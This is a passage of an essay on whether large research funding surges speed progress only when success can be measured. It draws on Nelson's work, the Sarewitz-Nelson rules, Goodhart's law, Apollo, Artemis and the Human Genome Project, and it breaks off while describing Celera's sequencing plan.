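# Clear success metrics and whether funding surges speed up progress

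## The claim that money speeds research only where success can be measured

A funding surge is a large increase, over a few years, in what a government or other funder spends on one research problem. The United States has used surges to land people on the Moon, sequence the human genome and fight cancer. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Some surges met their goals on time, but people still disagree about what others achieved.

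One common explanation for the difference is whether success can be measured. A Moon landing either happens or doesn't, and laboratories can count the DNA letters they have read. Each of these goals had a success metric, an observable quantity or event that informed people agree in advance will count as success. "Understand the brain" is a diffuse goal because there is no agreed test of whether anyone has done it. According to this argument, extra money speeds up research towards a goal with a success metric and does little for a diffuse one. The argument matters for AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems) because researchers there have not agreed on how to measure progress, and funders need to know how much more money the field can use.

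People who make this argument tend to conflate three questions: whether the goal was clear, whether anyone could measure progress towards it along the way, and whether scientists already knew most of what they needed. The answers can differ. A mathematician who sets out to prove a famous conjecture has a perfect success metric, since others can check the finished proof. But there is hardly any progress measure, meaning a quantity that shows before the end whether the work is getting closer to its goal, because half a proof may be nearly finished or worthless.

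The weak form of the claim is that, of two equally large surges on equally hard problems, the one with the better success metric will produce more progress per dollar. The strong form is that a surge without a success metric fails, or returns so little that the funder should have spent the money elsewhere.

Matched pairs of surges in which the metric made no difference would count against the weak form, as would cases in which a metric made things worse by steering researchers towards the wrong work. The strong form is easier to refute, at least in principle. One surge that plainly sped up progress on a diffuse goal would be enough, as long as the evidence of progress didn't come from a test agreed in advance. Some of the most frequently cited cases don't test the strong form because those surges had a metric. Their success is no evidence about surges without one, and their failure shows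 only that a metric isn't enough.

### Nelson's puzzle

The argument goes back to *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), in which Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools for many of its own citizens. John P. Nelson summarises the answer in *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), and measurement was only one part of it. The people behind the Moon programme shared an aim, started from powerful existing technology and could see whether a solution worked, whereas people who work on urban poverty disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it.

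Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, set out the reasoning in more detail. Some problems remain unsolved partly for lack of money. Drug companies see little profit in some tropical diseases, for example, and governments have spent little on them. But many problems remain unsolved even though a solution would make somebody rich. A better explanation is the strength of the underlying science. Nelson and Wolff had reported in 1997 that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences, but that doesn't explain why some sciences are so much stronger than others.

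Nelson tentatively suggests that people gradually build a strong science around a technology when they can run well-defined experiments on it and get clear results, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Aircraft designers, for example, had wind tunnels, and chemical engineers had pilot plants. For this to work, researchers must be able to isolate the technology from its surroundings, and what they learn in the laboratory must hold in ordinary use. Others must also be able to repeat the results in order to build on them.

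Teaching does badly on all of these. A method that works in one classroom may fail in the next, and often nobody can specify what the first teacher did in enough detail to copy it. The effects may take years to appear and come in several kinds. Nelson attributed the difficulty to teaching itself, which depends on skills that people can't write down and on what happens between the people in a room, rather than to the quality of education researchers. By contrast, sailors had a remedy for scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. Lime juice is a well-defined substance, anyone can follow an instruction to drink it, and the result was easy to see, so good feedback produced progress without any theory.

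By the end of the essay, Nelson makes the strong form of the claim, calling reliable feedback from variation in practice "a necessary condition for making progress". This is a claim about measures of progress, which are different from an agreed end goal. Nelson also presented it as a conjecture, with examples chosen to illustrate it, so it needs testing against other cases. His advice about money was narrower than the claim people now draw from it. Paying for better practice in a field with weak understanding is a "poor bet", so a funder should pay for the science first and expect to wait. This supports redirecting a funding surge, and perhaps slowing it down.

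He also thought that people can sometimes make a field easier to measure. Factory owners did this when they replaced loosely defined jobs with fixed routines and machines, which engineers could then experiment on. Schools could do some of this by standardising lessons and controlling more of children's lives, but most people would object long before experiments gave clear results. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) still listed education as an area of little progress, and gave global warming as a prime example of a problem where people badly need new technology and have struggled to get it.

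The economist Mariana Mazzucato draws the opposite lesson from the Moon programme. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, describes her as arguing that governments could solve problems such as poverty, dementia and climate change if they applied the programme's mission-driven methods. John P. Nelson sympathises with the ambition but objects in the 2021 review that Mazzucato never explains how those methods would work where experts disagree about what success is. I think no one has yet fully answered *The Moon and the Ghetto*.

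### Three rules, of which one concerns measurement

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, turned the argument into advice for policymakers. Their article in *Nature*, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", gave conditions under which research spending is likely to bring rapid progress on a social problem:

- Cause and effect: the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
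- Measurement: people must be able to judge the results by fairly unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
- Technical core: the research should improve a standardised method or body of knowledge that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson mainly contrasted vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing a disease, so it works even in a health system they considered dysfunctional, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Its benefits are hard to dispute. Vaccination began more with folk wisdom and trial than with basic science, and it gave researchers something to improve for two centuries. No method of teaching reading has won lasting and widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of better results even over a century. They did not conclude that governments should stop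 funding such research, but they wanted governments to describe it as a long-term search for basic knowledge, with a real chance of failure.

This contrast is weak evidence about metrics because vaccines pass all three tests and reading does poorly on all three. Cause and effect or the technical core could explain the gap just as well as measurement does. Reading is arguably an awkward example for the measurement rule anyway, since a school can test whether a child reads. It is harder to work out which teaching method caused the improvement and whether it would work elsewhere, and a better reading test would not help much with that.

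Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Their counterexample is Alessandro Volta's electric battery, which came from a chance result with no body of theory and no technical core behind it. But they do not say that Volta lacked a way to judge results, so the battery does not refute the strong claim about measurement.

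The same economists turn the rules into a formula. Each technology gets a score *p* between 0 and 1 on each rule. For a cautious decision-maker, the overall rating is the cube root of the product of three terms, one per rule, each equal to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Because the terms multiply, a zero on any rule makes the whole rating zero. The formula therefore assumes the strong form of the claim, which seems inconsistent with their statement that no rule is necessary. It is still useful for showing that the value of a better measure depends on a field's other strengths. Pumped hydropower, with scores of 0.5 for cause and effect, 0.8 for technical core and 0.2 for measurement, gets a rating of about 0.36. Raising the measurement score alone to 0.8 would lift the rating to about 0.74. If the technical core scored zero, the same improvement would leave the rating at zero.

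The scores are rough judgements. Almudi and colleagues gave batteries 0.5 on every rule and doubted that they could store electricity at the scale of a grid, yet grid operators have since installed them in large numbers. Sarewitz and Nelson made their own forecast, which Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes*. They recommended research on air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, over research on low-carbon energy. *Scrubbing Carbon Dioxide From Ambient Air* (2014), a presentation by Lackner, a physicist with a stake in an air-capture company, reproduces their reasoning. Air capture passes the measurement test easily, since anyone can count the tons removed, but that did not settle whether the technology was ready for a funding surge. On the technical core, they wrote only that the methods "seem technically feasible", a much lower bar than a core that already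 exists. Lackner's slides also include one outside cost estimate of $600 a ton and put the point of economic viability at $100.

Leya Mohsin makes a similar division in *The Science of Moonshots* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), arguing that a successful moonshot, or ambitious research programme, needs both a clear "what" and a clear "how". The Human Brain Project had a clear goal but no clear route to it. But by Mohsin's own account, the Human Genome Project also began without adequate technology and first had to fund its development. A funder can apparently pay for part of the "how" after the surge begins, so the condition is harder to apply in advance than in retrospect.

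### What a metric could do for a surge

A metric could help in four fairly distinct ways: choosing projects, learning from failure, coordinating teams and keeping political support. Choosing projects is the easiest to quantify, so the following example illustrates it, using assumed values for every input.

Suppose researchers propose 100 projects of equal cost, whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder sees only a score for each project and funds the highest-scoring projects first. The correlation between score and true value is 0.8 under a good measure and 0.2 under a poor one. The ten highest scores are on average about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. A project's expected value is 1 plus the correlation times that distance, so the top ten are worth 10 × (1 + 0.8 × 1.755), or about 24.0, under the good measure and about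 13.5 under the poor one. For the top fifty, the average distance is about 0.80, so they are worth about 82 under the good measure and 58 under the poor one.

| Projects funded | Total value, correlation 0.8 | Total value, correlation 0.2 | Gain from the better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 78% |
| Next 40 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 30% |
| All 50 | 81.9 | 58.0 | 41% |

The better measure matters most when money is scarce. A surge pays for the next forty projects, where the better measure's advantage drops to 30%. If the funder paid for all 100 projects, the total value would be 100 under either measure. The value per project also falls faster under the good measure, from 2.40 in the first ten to 1.45 in the next forty, because the funder has already taken the best ones. Under the poor measure it falls from 1.35 to 1.11. Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can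 spend before the value of each added dollar falls sharply. On selection alone, the badly measured field does not run out of absorptive capacity sooner, but it gets less for its money from the start.

The value of real research projects is probably spread less evenly than a bell curve. If a handful of projects produce nearly all the value, picking them matters more than these numbers suggest. Even so, better selection supports only the weak form of the claim. It gives no reason to expect a funding surge to fail just because it lacks a metric, so the strong form needs a different argument.

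Learning is the best candidate. Selection works on a fixed list of projects, whereas learning changes which projects are possible next. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each round of work improves a method by 10% when the team can tell better versions from worse ones. After ten rounds the method is about 2.6 times as good. A team that can't tell the difference keeps good and bad changes alike, and may end up where it began. The standard also has to stay the same over time. According to *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a set of slides on the same argument, criteria for better performance need to be "clear and stable". A success metric does little for this kind of learning if it gives a result only at the end.

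A clear measure of success also helps people coordinate. Sarewitz and Nelson observed that the plain benefits of vaccines let doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators work towards the same end without first settling whether vaccines work. In a research programme, a shared test lets one team accept another team's component. A long list of goals does not replace such a test. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, had 26 challenges and then added more. The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* relays Dan Turner-Evans's criticism that 26 was too many for a real moonshot.

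The case for metrics is weakest on political support. A visible success gives legislators something to defend, but also a reason to stop paying. Walter Valdivia, in *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), considers money for specific goals, such as curing a disease, more politically vulnerable than money for technologies with many uses. Valdivia and Ben Clark studied US research budgets over time and found that after a jump, agencies' budgets drift back to their long-run trend. NASA's did so after the Moon landings, even though they were about as clear a success as a programme can have.

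### When the measure becomes the target

The discussion so far treats the metric as fixed, but people change their behavior in response to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, pointed out that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. In its general form, Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes a target.

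Part of the problem appears even when everyone is honest. In the illustration above, the ten projects that score highest on the poor measure look 1.755 standard deviations better than average but are really about 0.35 better, because most of their apparent advantage is luck in the scoring. The correlation between score and value can then fall as researchers learn what earns a high score. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the top ten projects would be worth 13.5 instead of 24.0, and the funder might see no change in the scores. A funding surge makes this more likely because it raises the reward for scoring well. Valdivia, for example, thinks patents track the practical use of research better than publications do, but warns that universities also file spurious ones to look productive to their political patrons.

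Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that even an accurate metric can do harm. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In the simplest case, there are two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure only the first and pays a bonus for it. Moving an hour from the second task to the first earns the employee more and is no more tiring, so any bonus draws effort away from the second. If the employer needs both tasks done, and the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, a flat salary can work better than performance pay. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if they are paid for test scores, because the tests don't measure those qualities.

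The result matters for diffuse goals, where available metrics usually cover only part of what people want. A funder who ties a large funding surge to a partial metric may get less of the real goal than one who pays good researchers and leaves them alone. This is a problem for both the weak and strong forms of the claim. More measurement helps only if the measure covers enough of the goal or the funder keeps the rewards tied to it modest.

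### Low returns and unmeasured returns

Critics of diffuse research often treat its unclear returns as low, when they may be unmeasured. Valdivia writes that measuring the returns to a funding surge would take a credible account of what would have happened without it, a measure of the difference, and evidence that the research caused that difference. Each is hard to get. Counting new drug approvals, for instance, can mislead, because a drug that few patients can afford may do little for public health. A widely cited 1977 study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues put the median return from a small sample of innovations at 56% for society and 25% for the firms that made them, and Mansfield urged caution about even those figures. Valdivia concludes that supporters of large surges have little more than an informed intuition.

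The success of a funding surge is easy to see when its goal has a clear metric, but the gains from a surge with a diffuse goal may turn up years later in other fields, where people are unlikely to credit the surge. A list of famous successes will therefore contain too many projects with clear metrics, even if metrics make no difference to the outcome.

Surges can also disappoint for reasons that have little to do with measurement. After the NIH doubling ended, more researchers competed for a flat budget, and the success rate of grant applications fell from 30% to 12%. Many young scientists hired during the boom spent years in low-paid temporary posts. Valdivia suspects that such competition makes researchers more cautious, which could leave a field worse at the risky work the surge was meant to encourage.

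Economists can sometimes measure the returns to broad research after the fact, even if no success metric was agreed at the start. Daniel Gross, Bhaven Sampat and Hansen Zhang did this for a funding cut, in work that the Good Science Project describes. By the mid-1970s the US Department of Defense had reduced its university research contracts by nearly 70% in real terms from their late-1960s peak. The three economists compared universities, fields and scientists that had depended heavily on this money with others that had depended on it less. The more dependent universities and fields went on to produce fewer publications and train fewer PhDs, and innovation that drew on the affected science also declined. The military had spread the money across the physical sciences and engineering without a single end goal, so these declines are evidence against the strong form of the claim. However, the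 effects of a surge may not mirror those of a cut, and publications and patents only partly measure what the research was worth.

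## The Apollo programme and its one checkable goal

People who argue that research money needs a success metric usually begin with Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the end of the decade. This goal left very little to interpret, since neither a robot probe nor a crewed flight around the Moon would meet it. The requirement of a safe return also excluded a scheme that two employees of Bell Aerosystems proposed in 1962, in which one astronaut would land and wait on the Moon until NASA worked out how to bring him back. The decade could be taken to end with either 1969 or 1970, but Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 and so met the deadline on both readings.

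Kennedy's underlying aim was much vaguer. In April 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space, he asked for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win", as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, lists five official goals for Apollo, including American preeminence in space and the scientific exploration of the Moon. Only the landing had an obvious test. It was therefore partly a surrogate measure, meaning that it stood in for something people cared about but found harder to measure, in this case national prestige.

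Congress paid for it quickly. NASA's budget grew more than fivefold in three years:

| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ billion) | In 2025 dollars ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 14.9 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 27.1 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 52.8 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 70.1 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | 3.5% |
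| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 42.9 | 2.3% |

These figures cover all of NASA's spending, about three-fifths of which went to the lunar effort. The Planetary Society puts the cost of Apollo itself at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Including the preparatory Gemini flights and robot probes brings the total to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars. Stine gives lower figures of $19.4 billion for Apollo and a peak of 2.2% of federal spending. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, traced the $19.4 billion to an old table that omits buildings, salaries and nearly $1 billion of direct costs.

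### From one sentence to a list of tests

Engineers can break a Moon landing into steps and check each one. That gave Apollo progress measures as well as a success metric.

A lunar crew would have to survive in space for over a week, bring two spacecraft together and work outside in spacesuits, and nobody knew whether people could do all of this. The Gemini programme tested these abilities in ten crewed flights around the Earth in 1965 and 1966. Gemini 5 stayed up for eight days and Gemini 7 for almost fourteen, which showed that a crew could survive long enough. While Gemini 7 was in orbit, Gemini 6A flew to within about a foot of it. Gemini 8 made the first docking in March 1966, but a faulty thruster soon sent it spinning and forced the crew home early.

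Spacewalking went worse than NASA expected. NASA's first spacewalk, a short one by Ed White, looked easy, but a year later Eugene Cernan overheated and exhausted himself trying to do simple jobs. NASA added handholds and foot restraints and trained the next astronauts underwater, and on the last Gemini flight Buzz Aldrin worked outside without much trouble. This is the kind of learning Nelson described, with clear feedback from a test that astronauts could fail.

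NASA also sent robots to the Moon, because some scientists feared that a lander would sink into the dust. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, counts 21 robotic missions in seven years, costing about $12 billion in today's money. The robots photographed the surface, mapped possible landing sites and practised landing.

The numerical reliability targets were less useful. NASA wanted a 90% chance that a mission would succeed and a 99.9% chance that its crew would come home alive. Engineers could divide these targets among the spacecraft's parts. For example, if a mission needs twenty independent systems to all work, each must be about 99.5% reliable, since 0.995 to the twentieth power is about 0.90. But NASA could never have confirmed the crew target by flying, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk of losing a crew is below one in a thousand takes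 about 3,000 flights without a loss. An early General Electric calculation reportedly put the chance of a successful landing and return below 5%, and NASA's managers came to rely on ground tests, backup systems and studies of how each part might fail. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and no Apollo crew died in flight, although a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts in 1967.

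### How a fixed end point settled arguments

The biggest technical dispute was over the route. One plan was to fly a single large ship straight to the lunar surface and back, which would have needed a rocket far bigger than any NASA was building. Another was to launch the ship in pieces and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, pressed for a third plan, lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up to meet it.

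Houbolt's plan saved weight by leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in lunar orbit, since neither was needed on the surface. With the engines of the time, each ton that went from lunar orbit to the surface and back up needed roughly two and a half tons of fuel. The savings allowed one Saturn V rocket to launch the whole mission. But a failed docking near the Moon would strand the crew where nobody could help them.

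Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket team, had preferred to join the pieces in Earth orbit. In June 1962 he switched, telling his staff that lunar orbit rendezvous gave the best chance of success within the decade. NASA adopted it the next month, although Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept objecting into the autumn. Because the goal was fixed, they were arguing about which plan was most likely to land people and bring them back by the deadline. If the goal had been preeminence in space, supporters of Earth orbit could have replied that practice at assembling ships there would be more useful later, and it is hard to see what would have settled the argument.

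Stine compares Apollo with US energy research, which had no such goal. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government spent heavily on new energy technology. At its height, from 1975 to 1980, the programme averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Stine's figure for Apollo. Officials wanted a wider range of energy sources, products that would sell and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. People generally regard the energy programme as less successful than Apollo. However, the two programmes are too poorly matched to be a good test of the weak form of the claim. Stine's figure understates what Apollo cost, and NASA was its own customer, whereas new fuels had to compete with oil, which became much cheaper by 1986.

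### Clear destinations that nobody paid for

Two later presidents set out to send people back to the Moon and then to Mars. George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative in July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first landing. NASA estimated that it would cost $500 billion over 20 to 30 years, and Congress gave it almost no money. In 2004 George W. Bush announced the plan that became Constellation, with a return to the Moon by 2020. A review committee reported in 2009 that NASA could not complete it with the money planned, and Barack Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010. Congress saved the Orion crew capsule and a large rocket, but neither programme landed anyone on the Moon or Mars.

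These failures show that a destination and a date are not enough. They are weaker evidence on whether extra money speeds up progress when there is a clear metric, because neither programme came with a funding surge. NASA's total budget was $26.5 billion in 2004 and $27.3 billion in 2010, both in 2025 dollars.

*Success Factors in Human Space Programs* (2015), by the NASA systems engineer Harry Jones, examines why Apollo did better. Jones scored Apollo, the space shuttle, the International Space Station and the cancelled Constellation and Space Exploration Initiative programmes on 21 possible reasons for success. He judged eight of them necessary, including a clear goal, technical feasibility, an affordable cost and the support of the president and Congress. Apollo had all eight, Constellation had four and the Space Exploration Initiative had three.

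Apollo did without popularity, so popularity was not among the eight. The journal *Science* polled 113 scientists, and all but three saw no reason to rush a person to the Moon. Throughout the 1960s, most Americans told pollsters that the programme was not worth its cost, except in one poll around the time of the first landing. Jones concludes that politicians kept paying because the Cold War made them feel they had to. On this account, the goal was a good way to spend the money, but politicians provided the money because they feared the Soviet Union. Matt Hourihan, who followed research budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, went further in Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern ‘Moonshot’ Successful?* (2019), saying that resources, rather than big goals, characterise a moonshot.

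Jones marks the two cancelled programmes down for goal clarity because each combined a space station, a Moon base and a distant trip to Mars. If he is right, they fit the claim about metrics. But a Moon landing by 2020 was about as easy to check as Kennedy's goal, and knowing that a programme collapsed can make its goal look muddled. Jones also gives the space station full marks for a clear goal but later writes that it had no destination or timeline. With 21 factors and only five programmes, the scores can't show which factor mattered. His conclusion that crash programmes start "if and only if" there is urgent political necessity is a strong claim to base on essentially one crash programme.

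Having a checkable goal also made Apollo easy to stop. Richard Nixon's administration cancelled the last three planned landings. In its 1973 budget proposal, quoted by The Planetary Society, NASA said that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money. By then six crews had landed, and only the last of them had included a trained geologist. Success had been measured by landings, and the scientific exploration on Stine's list of goals came second.

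### Artemis, with the same test and less money

Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, is a better comparison because it has a similar test of success and steady funding since 2017. In 2019 the first Trump administration was aiming for a landing in 2024, and the target is now 2028. In February 2026 NASA turned the next mission, Artemis III, into a rehearsal in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that the flight was on track for mid-2027. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had told staff a month earlier that the flight was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the best case. That schedule would leave room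 for two landing attempts in 2028.

NASA has not decided which company's lander will make the first attempt. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will wait until tests make the choice obvious, so Artemis still has Apollo's advantage of a checkable goal. That advantage has not prevented waste. By June 2026, auditors had found that contracts for since-cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion, as Dinner (2026) reported in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*.

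Artemis differs from Apollo most in its funding. In 2025 dollars, the United States spent about $290 billion on Apollo up to the first landing, and Dreier expects Artemis to cost about $105 billion by 2028. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech, while Artemis would take eleven from the 2017 directive if it stays on schedule. On these numbers, the surge bought a faster landing at nearly three times the price. Dreier, whose organisation campaigns for space funding, thinks the timing of the money mattered more than the total. Apollo's money arrived early, when the engineering problems were hardest, whereas Artemis received about the same amount each year whatever problems it faced.

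The comparison with Artemis is rough. Artemis engineers know that a landing is possible and can buy rockets from private companies. But NASA lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, whereas its workforce more than tripled in the early 1960s. Still, Apollo and Artemis come closer than most pairs of programmes to having the same success metric but different funding, and Apollo, which had more money, moved faster.

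### Reaching the Moon and enriching the country

Apollo met its goal, but that doesn't show whether it was good value for the public. Supporters often say the research paid for itself through new technology and economic growth. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested part of this claim in *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth*, circulated in 2023 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

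Kantor and Whalley's main difficulty in *Moonshot* (2023) was that NASA hired firms that were already good at useful things, and those firms might have grown anyway. They therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies a space race required, without relying on NASA's own choices. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties had already been working on those technologies. Using data on manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others before and after the space race began. Before the race, the two groups had been growing at about the same rate.

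Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the industries with a head start received more NASA money and grew by about 35% to 50% in employment, capital and output relative to the others. But they did not become much more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Bigger benefits did not appear later either, as they might have if firms had needed time to learn to use the new technology.

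Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimate in *Moonshot* that each dollar of NASA contracts produced about 30 cents of extra output, and they call the effects "only modest". Their 2023 draft put the figure at $1.60, close to estimates for ordinary government spending. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on the exact number, but neither version supports the idea that Apollo research had unusually high returns.

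Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. If so, the reliance on existing knowledge that made Apollo a good candidate for a surge also limited what the rest of the economy could learn from it. NASA could plan backwards from a landing because the basic physics was known and rockets already worked. Nelson and Sarewitz's rule about a technical core would have predicted success here just as well as their rule about measurement, so we can't tell from Apollo which of the two factors mattered more.

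The study probably misses some of the benefits. It covers contractors in manufacturing but leaves out research at universities and NASA's own centres, and anything that foreign firms or service industries learned. The draft therefore describes its estimates of technological spillovers as likely lower bounds. The estimates also exclude the value of the landing itself, which Whalley thinks should be the main consideration in deciding whether a mission is worth funding.

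## The Human Genome Project and the count of base pairs

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of chemical letters called A, C, G and T. Every letter on one strand pairs with a fixed partner on the other, so biologists measure the length of DNA in base pairs. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about 3 billion base pairs. Sequencing DNA means reading its letters in order. A laboratory can count the letters it has read, and another can check them by reading the same stretch again. Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*, thought very few sciences could measure their progress so easily.

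The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading all 3 billion base pairs of human DNA. Two years earlier, a committee of the US National Research Council had recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, a total of $3 billion, or about a dollar per base pair. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* (Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted every part of the project to have numerical goals and a chance of making some step of the work five to ten times more efficient. The NIH and the Department of Energy ran the American side, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, became the third large funder. They declared the project complete in April 2003, two and a half years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

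NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) listed the goals next to the results. (NHGRI is the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the NIH that led the work.) The main ones were:

| | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
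| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each or less | Over 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents | November 2002 |
| Human sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, 99.99% accurate | 99% of that part, 99.99% accurate | April 2003 |

The two maps gave researchers landmarks along the chromosomes, so they would know where each piece of sequence belonged. Not all of these goals date from 1990, because the agencies wrote three five-year plans, in 1990, 1993 and 1998. They replaced the first plan early because, according to DOE, progress had been faster than expected. The 25-cent target comes from the 1998 plan, written when the planners knew much more about what was possible. The target in the first plan was 50 cents.

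### Eight years of work and 4% of the genome

*Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002) reports that by May 1998 the project had spent $1 billion and sequenced about 4% of the human genome. At that rate, it would have finished in about 2180. By June 2000 the project had a rough draft of about 90% of the genome.

The count of human base pairs sequenced was a good measure of the Human Genome Project's success, but a misleading measure of its progress for more than half of the project. Most of the early money went on maps, better methods and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and a roundworm. To judge that work, the managers needed other measures, such as the number of markers mapped and the cost per base.

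By 1991, people doubted that the Human Genome Project would reach its goal for the genetic map, because the existing type of marker was so slow to work with. NIH staff started a cheaper stopgap map, but a new kind of marker soon overtook it, and a French group used the new markers to map the whole genome at once. Once the map had passed its target, NHGRI cut back the funding and encouraged the researchers to move on to physical mapping. Without an agreed target, the field would have found it harder to decide that it had mapped enough.

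Sequencing became much faster and cheaper once it was the project's main task. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 base pairs a day. *The Human Genome Project* (2003), by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led the work at the three main funders, reports that by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 a second, around the clock. The basic chemistry had existed since the 1970s. The improvements came mainly from instruments that passed DNA through thin capillaries instead of slabs of gel, along with better enzymes, dyes and software. In Sarewitz and Nelson's terms, the project had a technical core from the start, although that core was initially far too expensive to use on a whole human genome.

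Sequencing the human genome took a fairly small share of the money. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) puts the worldwide cost at about $300 million for the draft and another $150 million for finishing it.

### Moving money to the fastest laboratories

Because every sequencing centre produced the same thing, NHGRI could compare them. Its managers received weekly counts of the finished bases that each centre had put in the public database. They were prepared to hand a slow centre's share of the genome to another, but never had to. They made the larger decisions when they awarded grants. Pilot projects that began in 1996 had given Francis Collins, the project's director, a good idea of which centres performed best, and NHGRI phased out those that could not keep up on output and cost.

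According to the budgets in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter, NHGRI's spending on sequencing centres surged from $23.3 million in 1996 to almost $200 million in 2002. Three centres received 51% of the money in 1996, 83% in 1999 and 96% in 2003. Some scientists disliked the change, including Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist, who complained that the project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia".

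Collins and colleagues recall that attempts to raise sequencing output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. In early 1999 Collins asked the centres for a tenfold increase within months, and the new capillary machines worked badly at first. The centres still achieved the increase, partly because the main task was now repetitive enough that they could hire technicians and run shifts. A field that depends on a few experienced researchers probably could not have used the money so quickly.

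Paying laboratories by the base could also have encouraged careless work, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Most of the sequence went straight into a database without peer review, and nobody was likely to repeat it. Felsenfeld and colleagues describe how NHGRI therefore had the centres check each other's work. In the second round, which began in September 1997, the centres exchanged 37 pieces of supposedly finished DNA, one of which was the wrong piece. Of the other 36, only 22 met the accuracy standard on the stricter of two checks, and three very poor ones contained almost half of the errors. More than half of the single-base errors appeared to be editing mistakes that the centres could correct from their existing data. The checks were a lot of work for laboratories already at full capacity, but without them the weekly counts would have been a much less reliable measure of progress.

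### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years for $300 million. The public project mapped where each large chunk of DNA belonged before breaking it up and reading it. Celera planned to skip the mapping, break the whole genome into random pieces and have a computer use their overlaps to put them in order.

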